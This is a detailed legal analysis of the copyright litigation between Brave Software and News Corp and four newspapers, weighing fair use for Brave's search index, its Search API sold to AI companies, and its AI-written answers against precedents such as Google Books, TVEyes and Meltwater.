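Brave may not be the first company to test the indexing argument against newspapers in this court. Dow Jones and the owner of the New York Post sued Perplexity there in October 2024. Perplexity has argued that the law "has always allowed providers of search technology to index the web", according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. The judge in Brave's case would read a decision in that one but would not be bound by it.

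### How well the five claims hold up

Brave would have to prove fair use, because it is a defense and the burden falls on the party that raises it.

Brave should have little trouble showing that search engines must copy web pages. In its answer, News Corp largely accepted Brave's description of indexing and stated that a search engine "copies" website content. This need to copy became more useful to Brave after *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a case about a silkscreen portrait based on a photograph, in which the Supreme Court looked for a justification for borrowing from the particular work. An artist who needs a picture of a celebrity can usually find another photograph, but a search engine cannot help anyone find the Tribune's investigation if it leaves that investigation out of its index. This argument justifies only the copying that search requires, so Brave would need a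 separate justification for text it keeps to supply longer passages to business customers.

The claim about purpose is also sound for a plain index. But Brave's argument for it, that News Corp doesn't offer a search engine, is poor because copyright covers some markets that the owner has never entered. A novelist who has never published a French translation, for example, can still stop someone else from selling one. Google was helped by the fact that a searchable index tells people about books without giving them the books, which would have been true even if the Authors Guild had run a search engine.

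Brave's claim that news is factual is the weakest of the five, at least in New York. Judge Leval declined to count the factual character of the authors' books in Google's favor, and wrote that nobody could seriously argue that others may freely copy news reports because they are factual. News Corp made a similar argument in its counterclaims, saying that reporters and editors choose what to include, how to order it and how much doubt to express about each fact, and that writing the opening paragraph, or "lede", is a craft of its own. The newspapers could make the same argument. The second factor rarely decides a case, though, so Brave could lose on it and still win on the index.

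Brave's two figures for the amount taken, a limit of 300 characters per snippet and an average of less than 1% of a page, are hard to reconcile for news stories. English text averages about six characters per word, including the space, so 300 characters is roughly 50 words. A snippet of that length would be less than 1% of a page only if the page had more than 5,000 words, and few news stories are that long. The story in the Times's test had 1,295 words, so a full-length snippet would be about 4% of it. Brave's average may still be accurate, because it apparently covers the whole web, not just newspaper articles, and many snippets will be shorter than the limit.

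Even so, 4% is a small share, and Brave's limit is almost exactly the 50 words or so that News Corp accepts from a lawful search engine. The two sides were also closer on the extra snippets than their filings suggest. News Corp said a single snippet ran to 150 to 260 words, but it may have counted five excerpts as one, since five excerpts of 300 characters come to about 250 words. Its reported examples of about 215 words from a New York Post article, 140 from a Barron's article and 120 from a Wall Street Journal article would fit that explanation. News Corp also alleged that the API had returned an entire Post article with minimal changes, which would fit only if the article was very short.

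No such reading can make Brave's limit consistent with the Times's test. A story of nearly 1,300 words has about 7,800 characters, and five excerpts of 300 characters would total only 1,500.

Copying a small percentage of a work can still weigh against fair use if it includes the most important part. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine quoted between 300 and 400 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, a full-length book. The Supreme Court held that this was not fair use, partly because the magazine had taken the heart of the book. This problem is more likely with news stories than with books, because reporters usually put the most important facts at the top. A 50-word snippet from the opening paragraph can give readers the whole point of a story, so they may not click through to it.

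Brave has a good reply to this in *Google Books*, although it is not known to have used it. Judge Leval recognized that a snippet would sometimes satisfy a searcher completely, such as a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio, finds it in a snippet and never obtains the biography. He held that such a loss generally does not count, because the student took a historical fact, which the author does not own. By the same logic, a newspaper has no copyright claim when a reader learns from a snippet that a mayor has resigned. The reply is weaker when the reader wanted the reporter's phrasing or analysis, but a 50-word snippet rarely contains much of either.

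The claim about links is true but proves less than Brave suggested, because naming a source does not make copying lawful. Links are relevant to whether a search result competes with the article or leads people to it. Brave said at one point in its complaint that it "directly benefits" publishers by sending them traffic, and at another only that its links "may promote" traffic, and it gave no numbers. News Corp admitted that the snippets of "certain search engines" may help people choose pages to visit and so bring publishers readers, but it did not admit this for Brave. Because Brave has less than 1% of the search market, it probably sends most newspapers few readers, but its ordinary snippets cannot be taking many readers from them either.

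Courts also ask what would happen to the market if everyone did what the defendant does. For most defendants this is a dangerous question, since a small amount of copying can look harmful once a judge multiplies it. For a plain search index it is helpful, because Google and Bing have been doing the same thing on a vastly larger scale for decades, and newspapers generally want to appear in their results. (Whether that amounts to permission for Brave is a separate defense.)

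Finally, News Corp argued that its licensing deals disprove fair use. It listed its own deals with OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's with Condé Nast, Axel Springer and the Financial Times, Meta's with Reuters, and Google's with the Associated Press. These deals show that AI companies will pay for journalism. As News Corp described them, they do not show that anyone pays to include a page in an ordinary search index. Even if someone did, lost license fees do not count as harm under *HathiTrust* when the use is transformative. The deals should count much more against the API than against the index.

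Brave probably has the better case on the index alone. The newspapers would need to persuade a court that two Second Circuit decisions allowing complete copies for search don't apply here, and the most natural grounds for that argument have little to do with indexing.

### What Brave does with the copies afterwards

The main objection is that a defense of indexing does not settle what Brave may do with the index. News Corp wrote in its answer that tolerating copies made "for the limited purpose of operating a lawful search engine" gave Brave no permission to resell the articles. In its original letter, which Stempel quoted, News Corp had accused Brave of "selling the purloined content" to some of the technology companies it publicly criticizes.

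The newspapers make a broader version of the objection, since their first count, as Rijo describes it, has no exception for ordinary search. They can therefore argue either that the copying was never fair use, or that Brave lost the protection search engines have when it used its index to supply another business.

Brave's best reply is that courts judge each use separately. The *Warhol* decision confirmed that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Brave therefore can't justify the API by pointing to the index, but the newspapers also shouldn't be able to use the API as evidence that the index is unfair. *Google Books* partly supports this argument. Google had given libraries digital copies of the books they had supplied, and the authors objected that the libraries might misuse them. The court considered this objection separately from Google's search service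 and would not hold Google liable on the basis of speculation. However, each library received scans of books it already had, whereas Brave's customers pay for text from articles that they may never have licensed.

The history of the products gives the reply some support. According to News Corp, Brave bought the search technology of a company called Tailcat in 2021, released Brave Search in full in June 2022, and did not start selling the Search API until May 2023. Brave can therefore say that it built the index for search and found another use for it later. This argument works well for an article copied in 2022, but less well for one published in 2025, which Brave copied into an index that already served paying AI companies. In a February 2026 blog post that News Corp quotes, Brave said that the API "now supplies most of the top-10 LLMs" with search data. A court could reasonably conclude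 that Brave now copies news stories for both search and the API. None of the four search cases decided how to treat a copy made for both purposes.

Brave's own filings make it harder to separate the index from the API's output. In 2025 Brave told the California court that a chatbot's use of its search engine was "legally no different" from a person's. That position made sense when Brave was describing 300-character excerpts, because it extended the strong defense of search to the more doubtful business of selling results. If the newspapers prove that the API delivers whole articles, the same position would give the court a reason to judge the index by the API's output, which under *Google Books* determines whether a complete copy is excessive. Brave would do better in New York to keep the two apart. A judge who accepted the separation could let Brave keep its index and order it to limit how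 much of each article it delivers, and Brave could hardly call a 300-character limit unworkable when it has already described its excerpts as that length.

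## Whether Brave may sell search results to AI companies

Brave mainly defends its Search API by arguing that the law should treat a chatbot that searches the web like a person who does. In its March 2025 complaint against News Corp, Brave wrote that the API lets chatbots "essentially step into the shoes of a Brave search engine user". By this reasoning, if Brave may show a snippet to a person, it may also send one to software that searches on a person's behalf. Brave is not known to have made this argument to the four newspapers, but a defense of the API in New York will probably start with it.

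The argument is reasonable but limited. Copyright law has no rule that only people may read search results. A program that looks through a list of links, picks the most promising page and visits the publisher's site does roughly what a person does, and the publisher can still block it or ask for payment.

But according to Brave's complaint, a person gets one snippet for each website, while a chatbot may get up to five, to "facilitate the task being performed by the chatbot". Some of these are "alternate snippets for AI", which Brave takes from the same pages and does not show to people who use its search engine. A person uses a snippet to decide whether to open a page, but a chatbot uses snippets to answer a question, and with enough text it can do so without opening the page.

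### What customers bought

The API is cheap. *Brave Search API Pricing*, a listing checked on November 26, 2026, gives a price of $5 per 1,000 requests, or half a cent per search. The largest customers probably pay less. Brave reported "billions of weekly API calls" in the February 2026 blog post that News Corp quotes. Even one billion calls a week would bring in $260 million a year at the list price, but Brave's reported annual revenue was only about $100 million in 2025. Growth since then or free use may explain some of the gap.

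When News Corp sent its letter in February 2025, Brave sold the API in tiers. "Data for Search" included ordinary snippets. "Data for AI" cost more and added the extra snippets and AI-written summaries. According to Brave's help page for API customers, neither plan allowed them to keep any part of what they received. To do that, they needed a plan with "storage rights", which let them save the entire response to a query. News Corp quotes Brave's description of these rights, which included permission for premium customers to "store data to train AI models".

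The difference between the plans matters for Brave's defense. A customer who followed the rules of an ordinary plan used the text to answer a question and then discarded it, which is at least similar to what a person does with a page of search results. A customer with storage rights, however, could build a permanent collection of article text. When a company trains a model on text it saved months earlier, nobody is searching, so the chatbot can't be taking a searcher's place.

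In its 2025 complaint, Brave defended the use of search results when a chatbot answers a question. It mentioned training in only one sentence, which distinguished News Corp's training licenses from Brave's own service, and it did not mention storage rights. Brave asked for a declaration covering its conduct "as described above", so even a complete victory in California would not have settled whether it may sell text for training.

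The newspapers have made training a large part of their case. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* summarized both suits as accusing Brave of selling scraped news to AI makers for training data. Brave will need a separate defense against this accusation, and it has not published one. Few customers may have bought storage rights, or those who did may have kept little news, but only Brave and its customers have the records that would show this.

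### Brave's 2023 statement about rights

Brave has faced this accusation since at least July 2023, when the developer Alex Ivanovs published *The Shady World of Brave Selling Copyrighted Data for AI Training* on his site Stack Diary. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Brave Selling Your Site's Content to Train AIs?*, Ivanovs had signed up for the API to see what an AI company would receive. One of his two concerns was the extra snippets.

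Brave's chief of search, Josep Pujol, replied to him. In the passages News Corp quotes, Pujol said Brave was selling rights to the API's output, "not rights to content, copyrighted or not". According to Novaknown, Brave also claimed a right to charge for its search engine's output and to set the terms on which customers use it, and said that every search engine normally draws on the text of web pages. On Brave's community forum, a user called Daniel19 asked whether the reports were accurate. The reply was "both yes and no", with a link to the Stack Diary article and the same quotation about output.

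The statement is fair as a description of Brave's contracts. A company that runs a database can charge for access, forbid resale and decide who may keep copies. Some of what the API returns is Brave's own work or not protected by copyright, including the ranking of the results, the links, and structured details such as a film's release date.

But the output also contains sentences copied from articles, and for those sentences the output and the content are the same thing. Brave cannot give its customers a permission it does not have. Pujol in effect concedes this by telling customers that they get no rights to the underlying articles. The statement therefore does not settle whether Brave may copy and deliver the text, or whether customers may use it. A customer who paid extra for a plan described as allowing storage for AI training might also understandably think it had bought permission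 to train.

### How much text the API returns

The two sides describe the API's output very differently, and to some extent they are probably describing different products. The figures below are for text from a single page, compared with the 1,295-word story the Times used in its test.

| Output from one page | Words | Share of the Times story | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet of 300 characters | About 50 | 4% | Brave Software |
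| Five snippets of 300 characters | About 250 | 19% | Brave Software |
| Five extra snippets of about 150 to 260 words each | 750 to 1,300 | 58% to 100% | News Corp |
| The Times's test | 1,291 | 99.7% | Rijo |

Taken literally, the figures News Corp alleges for the period before March 2025 would mean that customers could receive most of an ordinary news story, but News Corp may have counted five short excerpts as one long one. Brave's current documentation, *Service APIs*, offers "up to 5 additional excerpts per search result" for news searches. If the old limit of 300 characters per excerpt still applies, those five excerpts and the ordinary snippet would total about 300 words.

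The Times's result is much larger. It probably reflects the newer services that Brave built for AI models, which do not work in units of 300 characters. skills.sh's *web search*, a guide to Brave's API for AI agents, describes one of these services as returning extracted chunks of text with "token budget control", which means the customer can influence how much text comes back. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.)

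How damaging the test is to Brave therefore depends on what the Times typed and which settings it chose, neither of which can be determined from the word count alone. If the Times entered the exact headline and asked for as much text as possible, it showed that a customer who wants a whole article can get one. The result is much worse for Brave if the Times asked an ordinary question about the news and kept the default settings, because customers may then be getting whole articles without trying.

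Even on the first of these assumptions, the test is useful evidence. If the Times has reported it accurately, Brave had almost the complete text of the story, and no effective limit kept the API from returning it. The Second Circuit gave weight to this kind of evidence in *Authors Guild v. Google*, where the plaintiffs' failure to extract more than 16% of a book helped to show that Google's limits worked. But a test of one article cannot establish how often the API returns full text, or whether any AI company ever received this story. Records of real searches would be the best evidence on those points, but according to *Brave Search API Pricing*, Brave keeps query logs for up to 90 days. Records from before August 2026 may therefore be gone unless Brave began to preserve them because of the News Corp dispute or the Times's complaints.

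Brave could also object that the test was artificial. Perplexity made this argument against the Times and the Chicago Tribune in a motion of February 27, 2026, blaming the copying they complained of on "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behavior, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). The objection is stronger for a chatbot, whose ordinary users rarely ask it to recite an article, than for an API that exists to supply text. Brave also would not have a complete defense just because the Times asked for its own story. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a photography company sent an investigator to order copies of its pictures from a photo lab, and the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions do not bind New York courts, held that the copies still infringed.

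### The closest precedents

The search cases that support Brave's defense of its index all involved services that helped people find something. Two New York cases about selling news excerpts to businesses are closer to Brave's sale of search results through its API, and the seller lost both.

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the broadcasts searchable by the words spoken in them. Businesses and other professional users paid $500 a month to search for terms and watch unlimited clips of up to ten minutes each. On appeal, Fox News challenged the function that let customers watch clips, but not the search function. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit gave TVEyes modest credit for helping customers find the few minutes they needed among thousands of hours of television. It still rejected its fair use defense, because TVEyes delivered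 nearly everything from Fox that a customer would want to see and deprived Fox of money it could have earned by licensing the clips.

This is the most serious precedent against Brave. It binds the Manhattan court, and it distinguishes a tool for finding content from the sale of the content found, a distinction the newspapers need. It also shows why Brave's skill at picking relevant passages is a weak defense. A customer with a question about a city budget may want only three paragraphs of a long article, and if the API selects those three, it has supplied everything the customer wanted from the newspaper.

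The best way for Brave to distinguish *TVEyes* is by length. A ten-minute clip could contain a complete news segment, while a 50-word snippet is rarely a complete news story. This would be a good answer if Brave could show that its 300-character limit applies to everything it sells. However, *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) suggests that even short excerpts may be too much. Meltwater scanned news websites for terms its business customers had chosen and sent them reports on the matching stories. A typical entry had up to 300 characters from the opening of the article and a shorter passage around the search term. Meltwater argued that it was a search engine, but Judge Denise Cote, of the Manhattan court that will hear the newspapers' suits, found that it was a substitute for news services that paid AP for the same material. The excerpts contained between 4.5% and 61% of the articles at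 issue, and customers clicked through to the AP stories less than 0.1% of the time.

*Meltwater* is a trial court's decision, so the judge in Brave's case may disagree with it. It also predates the Second Circuit's two decisions in favor of book search, and a court might now be more willing to allow a short excerpt with a link. But Brave can hardly claim that its product is further from the news business than Meltwater's was. Its ordinary snippets are about as long as Meltwater's opening excerpts, and its paying customers may get several snippets from each page.

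Brave could answer that its customers don't read the excerpts as news, because their models turn the text into something new. That is true of many answers, but the customers are the ones changing the text. In *Infinity Broadcast v. Kirkwood* (1998), Wayne Kirkwood sold access to distant radio stations over the telephone. His customers used the broadcasts for work, such as checking that stations had played their advertisements. The Second Circuit held that Kirkwood himself only retransmitted the radio signal, and that his customers' different purpose did not make the retransmission transformative. The same reasoning would count against Brave whenever its API passes on an article's sentences unchanged.

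The Supreme Court's decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) leads to a similar result through different reasoning. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to Vanity Fair as the basis for one illustration by Andy Warhol, but Warhol made a series. After Prince died in 2016, Condé Nast paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series on a magazine cover, and Goldsmith received nothing. The Court considered only the 2016 license, not whether Warhol had been entitled to make the series. It found that the foundation had used the picture for substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince.

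If a court looks at the API in this way, it will examine Brave's sale of a particular passage to a particular kind of customer. News publishers now license article text to AI companies too, so selling several hundred words for use in a chatbot's answer looks much like a sale under one of those licenses, just as the foundation's sale looked like one of Goldsmith's. The approach can also help Brave, because a court that judges each use separately need not rule against the whole API. It can distinguish a response with links and one short snippet per page from a response with a full article, and a plan that forbids storing results from one that sells the right to store them.

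The most recent appeals decision on AI training is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material derived from the short case summaries in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit held on September 29, 2026 that this was not fair use. It did not help ROSS that it had bought the material from another company, LegalEase, which had prepared it with the help of Westlaw. The newspapers' lawyer, Steven Lieberman, made the same point about Brave's customers when he said that "buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

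Still, *ROSS* gives the newspapers limited support. The Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, and its rulings do not bind courts in New York. ROSS was also building a direct competitor to Westlaw, whereas a general chatbot competes with a newspaper only for some questions. But ROSS had a better case than Brave in one respect. Its users received court opinions, which are in the public domain, and never saw the summaries used to train the tool, while Brave's customers receive the newspapers' own sentences.

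Together, these cases make the API much harder to defend than the index. Brave has a respectable argument for supplying links and one short snippet per page, although *Meltwater* weighs against it. Its argument for supplying five excerpts per page is doubtful. If the Times can prove that the API routinely returns whole articles, Brave's fair use defense will very probably fail for that part of the business.

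### Whether lost license fees count as harm

The newspapers say that Brave threatens their licensing income, an argument News Corp made in more detail in its counterclaims. News Corp argued that Brave was bypassing the deals AI companies have signed with publishers and so avoiding a price the market had already set. The most relevant deal in the newspapers' suits is Amazon's with the Times. Amazon reportedly pays $20 million or more each year, which at Brave's list price would buy at least four billion searches of Brave's entire index.

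The standard objection is that this reasoning is circular, because a copyright owner is entitled to a license fee only if the use is not fair, which is what the court must decide. An owner can also offer to sell a license for anything, including a quotation in a book review, so if every unpaid fee counted as market harm, the fourth fair use factor would always favor the owner.

The Second Circuit faced this objection in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about company scientists who photocopied journal articles. The majority tried to avoid circularity by counting only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up a clearinghouse that sold permission to photocopy, so those fees counted. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented and called the reasoning circular, because such a market would develop only if courts rejected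 fair use. In 2018 he wrote the *TVEyes* opinion, which counted Fox's lost license fees.

Judges in AI cases disagree about whether lost licensing fees for AI training count as market harm. In June 2025, two federal judges in California declined to count them in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. A few months earlier, the trial judge in *ROSS* had counted harm to the potential market for AI training data.

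Brave replied differently in its 2025 complaint, arguing that News Corp might sell training licenses but had nothing like the API, because no publisher can search the whole web for a chatbot and return the relevant passages within moments. This is correct, so a license from the Times could not replace Brave's service. But for questions about the news, the text Brave supplies could well replace a license from the Times. The two publishers' deals are also closer to what Brave sells than its argument about training licenses suggests. News Corp says that its deals cover current articles as well as its archive, and the Times announced in 2025 that Amazon could show summaries and short excerpts of its journalism in products such as Alexa.

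The newspapers still have to connect the API to a loss. Mistral, one of the five customers they name, signed a deal in January 2025 to use stories from the news agency Agence France-Presse in its chatbot's answers. The deal is further proof that a market exists, but it also shows that a company can buy from Brave and still pay a publisher. The newspapers' best evidence would be an AI company that broke off license talks because it could get the same articles from Brave, but no such case is publicly known. They may not need one, since the court in *TVEyes* relied on the value of the market that TVEyes had entered and did not require a particular lost sale. The court also gave no weight to TVEyes's failed attempt to get a license from Fox, so Brave can't rely on the breakdown of its talks with News Corp.

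Whether the circularity objection succeeds will therefore probably depend on the court's ruling on the first factor. If the court decides that a short snippet helps a chatbot find sources and is transformative, it can disregard the lost fees, as the Second Circuit did for book search. If it decides that the API delivers articles to businesses that would otherwise have to license them, existing licenses will considerably weaken Brave's position.

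### Liability for what customers do with the text

When the API sends a passage to a customer, Brave itself makes or transmits the copy, so the newspapers can claim direct infringement. They need the contributory and vicarious counts for what customers then do with the text, such as training a model on it or showing it to their own users.

Both counts require proof that a customer infringed. In a passage that Rijo quotes from both complaints, the newspapers allege that the AI companies are "knowing receivers of that stolen content", but a customer can know that a publisher objects without infringing. Among Brave's customers, the Times has made its most detailed case against Perplexity. It sued Perplexity in December 2025 over answers that it called "identical or substantially similar" to its articles, as reported in IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025).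 The Times said these answers went well beyond the snippets in ordinary search results. Perplexity replied in its February motion that the answers came from its users' queries, "not any volitional conduct by Perplexity". Even if the Times wins that case, it would have to show in this one that the text came through Brave, since Perplexity also runs its own crawler.

Brave might argue, as Perplexity has, that its customers make the copies when they send queries. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), which held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings they ordered on its remote video recorder. The argument seems unlikely to work for Brave, because Brave's own systems collected the articles and choose which passages to send. It could also hurt Brave, because the two secondary counts require an underlying infringement,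 and a customer's infringing copy would be one.

Contributory infringement became much harder to prove in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were repeatedly sharing pirated music, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. Under the ruling, a plaintiff must show either that the company induced the infringement, for example by promoting its service for that purpose, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. It is not enough that the company knew some customers were infringing and kept serving them.

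*Cox* helps Brave. The Times says Brave ignored repeated requests to stop. Those requests would have been central to the contributory infringement count before *Cox*, but they now prove rather little without evidence of intent. The API also has obvious lawful uses. Customers can use it to find links, check facts or look up government documents, and many of the billions of pages it searches belong to people who want as many readers as possible.

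But unlike Cox, which provided an internet connection and had no part in choosing the songs, Brave chose what to collect and supplies the text that its customers are accused of copying. The newspapers can also point to Brave's sales material as evidence of inducement. Brave listed training foundation models among the API's uses, publicized Anthropic's use of it to train Claude 2, and charged extra for the right to store text for training. If training on news articles without a license is infringement, Brave explicitly promoted an infringing use. But Brave was only advertising a use it considered lawful if training is fair use, or if it honestly and reasonably believed so. No appeals court has settled whether training generative AI is fair use, so intent to infringe will be difficult to prove, and even more so for grounding on the ordinary plans, where Brave told customers not to keep the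 text.

*Cox* did not change the test for vicarious infringement. An appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox in 2024 because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, and the Supreme Court did not take up the point. Brave charges by the request, so it earns a little more each time a customer retrieves an article. It would reply that a search returning a Times story costs the same as one returning a recipe, and that customers pay for access to the web as a whole. The newspapers would have to show that access to articles like theirs is part of what attracts customers. News Corp quotes Brave's advertising of the API's "extensive coverage of recent events around the world", which could help them show this.

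The other requirement for vicarious liability is control over the infringement. Brave can cancel an account, limit the length of its output and decide by contract who may store text. It can't see inside Anthropic's or Mistral's systems, and it probably has no practical way to stop a model from repeating a passage it has already received. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit found that Google lacked the necessary control over websites that displayed infringing pictures, even though Google could end its advertising contracts with them. Brave has more control over its customers than Google had over those websites, since it can cut off the supply of text. The newspapers therefore probably have a better chance with the vicarious count than with the contributory one.

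### The search-engine safe harbor

In 2025, Brave mentioned the safe harbor in section 512(d) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to the California court but did not claim its protection. Brave could still raise it as a defense in New York, but the provision fits the API poorly.

Section 512(d) protects a service from damages when it refers or links users to "an online location containing infringing material". The typical case is a search engine that links to a pirated film. To qualify, the service must remove the link promptly once it receives a proper notice or otherwise learns of the infringement, must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control, and must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers.

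A newspaper's own website is not a location containing infringing material, so when the API returns a link to a story on the Times's site, the link is lawful and Brave does not need the safe harbor. If the API returns the text of the story, Brave is delivering a copy, which is more than referring or linking. The newspapers' complaint about the API is almost entirely about that text. Section 512(d) could help Brave only in marginal cases, such as when the API links a customer to an unauthorized copy of a Tribune article on somebody else's website.

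The same law has a separate safe harbor for caching, which covers certain temporary copies. A federal court in Nevada applied it to Google's stored copies of web pages in *Field v. Google* (2006). Brave is not known to have relied on this safe harbor. It would be a slightly better match because it concerns stored copies, but it requires the service to pass material on without modifying it. Brave extracts passages, reorganizes them for AI models and sells some customers the right to keep them, which is very different from storing a temporary copy of a page.

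## AI-written answers shown to Brave's own users

Brave also uses its index to answer questions from Brave Search users. It supplies the finished answers to them directly, without going through an AI customer.

Brave introduced AI-written answers in March 2023 as the Summarizer, later renamed AI Answers. According to News Corp's July 2026 counterclaims, when a user enters a query, Brave's software searches the index for relevant pages and gives the results and the query to a language model, which writes an answer from the results. Brave adds citations and links. The newspapers say Ask Brave works in much the same way. Ask Brave, launched in September 2025, differs mainly in giving longer answers than the short paragraph the Summarizer placed above the ordinary results. It also accepts follow-up questions.

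The Summarizer could also rewrite the snippet under an individual search result. In a 2023 blog post that News Corp quotes, Brave called this "a summary of a single source (such as a press article)". Summarizing one article is riskier under copyright law than combining several reports, because the model can easily follow the article point by point instead of having to reorganize the material.

### Brave's defense of its summaries

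In its March 2025 complaint against News Corp, Brave Software argued that its summaries were fair use. It said that they were short and that they cited and linked to their sources, and that Google and Bing offered similar features. Stempel quotes Brave calling them "high-level summaries". Brave is not known to have repeated any of these claims in reply to the four newspapers, and the complaint could not have covered Ask Brave, which did not exist yet.

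The claim about length was reasonable for a paragraph at the top of a results page, but it is much less convincing for a product designed to give detailed answers.

News Corp admitted that some of Brave's summaries link to their sources. But links help publishers only if people click on them, and the available evidence suggests that few do. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that need no further reading. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Times, the Tribune and CNN cite a larger drop in their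 suits against Perplexity, with AI bots sending publishers over 95% less traffic than traditional search.

Neither figure is about Brave. Brave would have to prove fair use, but it may have little evidence of how often its users click, because it says it does not collect their data. The newspapers' own traffic records might show how many readers arrive from Brave Search.

The comparison with Google and Bing shows that AI summaries are a normal part of search, but a common practice can still infringe copyright. Google also faces a lawsuit over its summaries, which Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone, filed in September 2025 under antitrust law rather than copyright law.

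### The Chicago Tribune answer

In the newspapers' best-known example, Ask Brave allegedly reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article, Novaknown reported. That is about as much text as 24 ordinary snippets. Press coverage doesn't include the prompt or the article's full length, so it is unclear what share of the article the user received.

If the allegation is accurate, Brave probably gave the model at least 1,200 words of the article. A model can sometimes reproduce an old, widely copied text from its training, but it is unlikely to reproduce that much of a local news story unless the story is in its input. That amount is almost five times the limit Brave described in 2025 for a chatbot using its API.

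The prompt matters because Brave will probably argue that the newspapers engineered the result. OpenAI made this argument against the Times in February 2024, complaining that the newspaper had given ChatGPT parts of the articles it wanted the model to reproduce. Few ordinary users would do that. The argument would be weaker for Ask Brave, because a model that already has the article in its input can reproduce it without such prompting.

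There are at least three possibilities for the Tribune prompt:

- **A question about the news.** Someone might have asked what the Tribune found out about a local scandal. Ordinary users enter questions like this all the time, so a 1,200-word copy in reply would be very damaging for Brave.
- **A request for the article itself.** Someone might have entered the headline and asked for the full text. Most users would not do this, but it is a natural thing to try after running into a paywall, so Brave could not dismiss it as something only a lawyer would do.
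- **A series of follow-up requests.** Someone might have asked for one paragraph after another until most of the article had appeared. A reader with a normal interest in the story would be unlikely to bother.

Brave could also object that one answer does not establish a pattern. Perplexity has made a similar argument against the Times and the Tribune. According to Bloomberg Law, Perplexity told the court that the newspapers had given only 11 examples of substantially similar output and had alleged no supporting facts for 3,234 of the 3,240 works in the suit.

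But even a low rate of copying could produce many copies. In its complaint against Perplexity, The New York Times cited a July 2025 study that found that 1.7% of outputs from Perplexity's API cited the Times. If the same percentage applied to the tens of millions of AI answers that Brave reports giving every day, several hundred thousand would cite the Times. Most of those answers might copy nothing protected by copyright, and only a sample of real answers could show how many copy protected text.

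### Facts, abridgments and verbatim text

In its complaint against Perplexity, the Times objected to "verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions, summaries, or abridgements" of its work. Copyright law does not treat all of these alike. Suppose the Tribune publishes a long investigation showing that the city paid a contractor for road repairs that nobody did.

If the Tribune reported that a city had paid for repairs that were never made, Ask Brave could state that, and the amount paid, in two sentences of its own. The Tribune would have no copyright claim over those sentences, even if its reporters had spent a year on the story. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright protects original expression, not the effort of gathering facts. Perplexity's Jesse Dwyer relied on the same principle when he said "You can't copyright facts" in response to CNN's suit.

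State law is unlikely to give the newspapers a claim where copyright law does not. In *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011), investment banks tried to stop a website from quickly reporting their stock recommendations. The Second Circuit held that federal copyright law preempted their claim under New York law.

Brave therefore has a very strong defense for the wording of such an answer. But Brave also put the Tribune's text into the model's input. Britannica (2025) sued Perplexity over the same kind of step, alleging infringement at an "input stage" as well as in the answers. If a court accepts that theory, Brave will need a fair use defense even for an answer that copies no protected expression.

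Brave could cite *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) in its defense. Accolade copied Sega's game code to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console, and the Ninth Circuit found this fair because Accolade had no other way to reach the unprotected parts of the code. Brave likewise can't extract facts from an article without copying it into a system that can read it. However, Accolade used what it learned to make new games, whereas Brave often uses an article to answer the same question the article answers. In a report released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office said that retrieving news articles to summarize them is less likely to be transformative than providing links. Courts do not have to follow the report, and no appeals court has settled the question.

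A longer answer might closely abridge the Tribune's story, rewording most of the sentences but beginning with the same unrepaired street, introducing the same residents in the same order and ending on the same quotation. The Copyright Act lists abridgments among derivative works, meaning works based on an earlier one, and gives the copyright owner control over them.

The Second Circuit applied this to news in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold businesses English abstracts of articles from Japanese newspapers. Translation had changed every word, but most of the abstracts followed the articles almost sentence by sentence. The court held that those abstracts infringed copyright and were not fair use. Brave's models can produce similarly close paraphrases of an article in its original language.

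New York judges have since applied similar reasoning to AI. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the newspapers' litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over short summaries of its articles. He found that the summaries differed too much from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

Cohere, one of Brave's alleged customers, made the same argument after publishers including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Politico sued it over answers from its Command models, which can also retrieve articles when a user asks a question. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the argument and refused to dismiss the publishers' claim over summaries. She found that some of the examples went well beyond restating facts because they borrowed the articles' phrasing and followed their organization. This is probably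 the ruling most relevant to Ask Brave, since it concerns news, retrieval and reworded answers.

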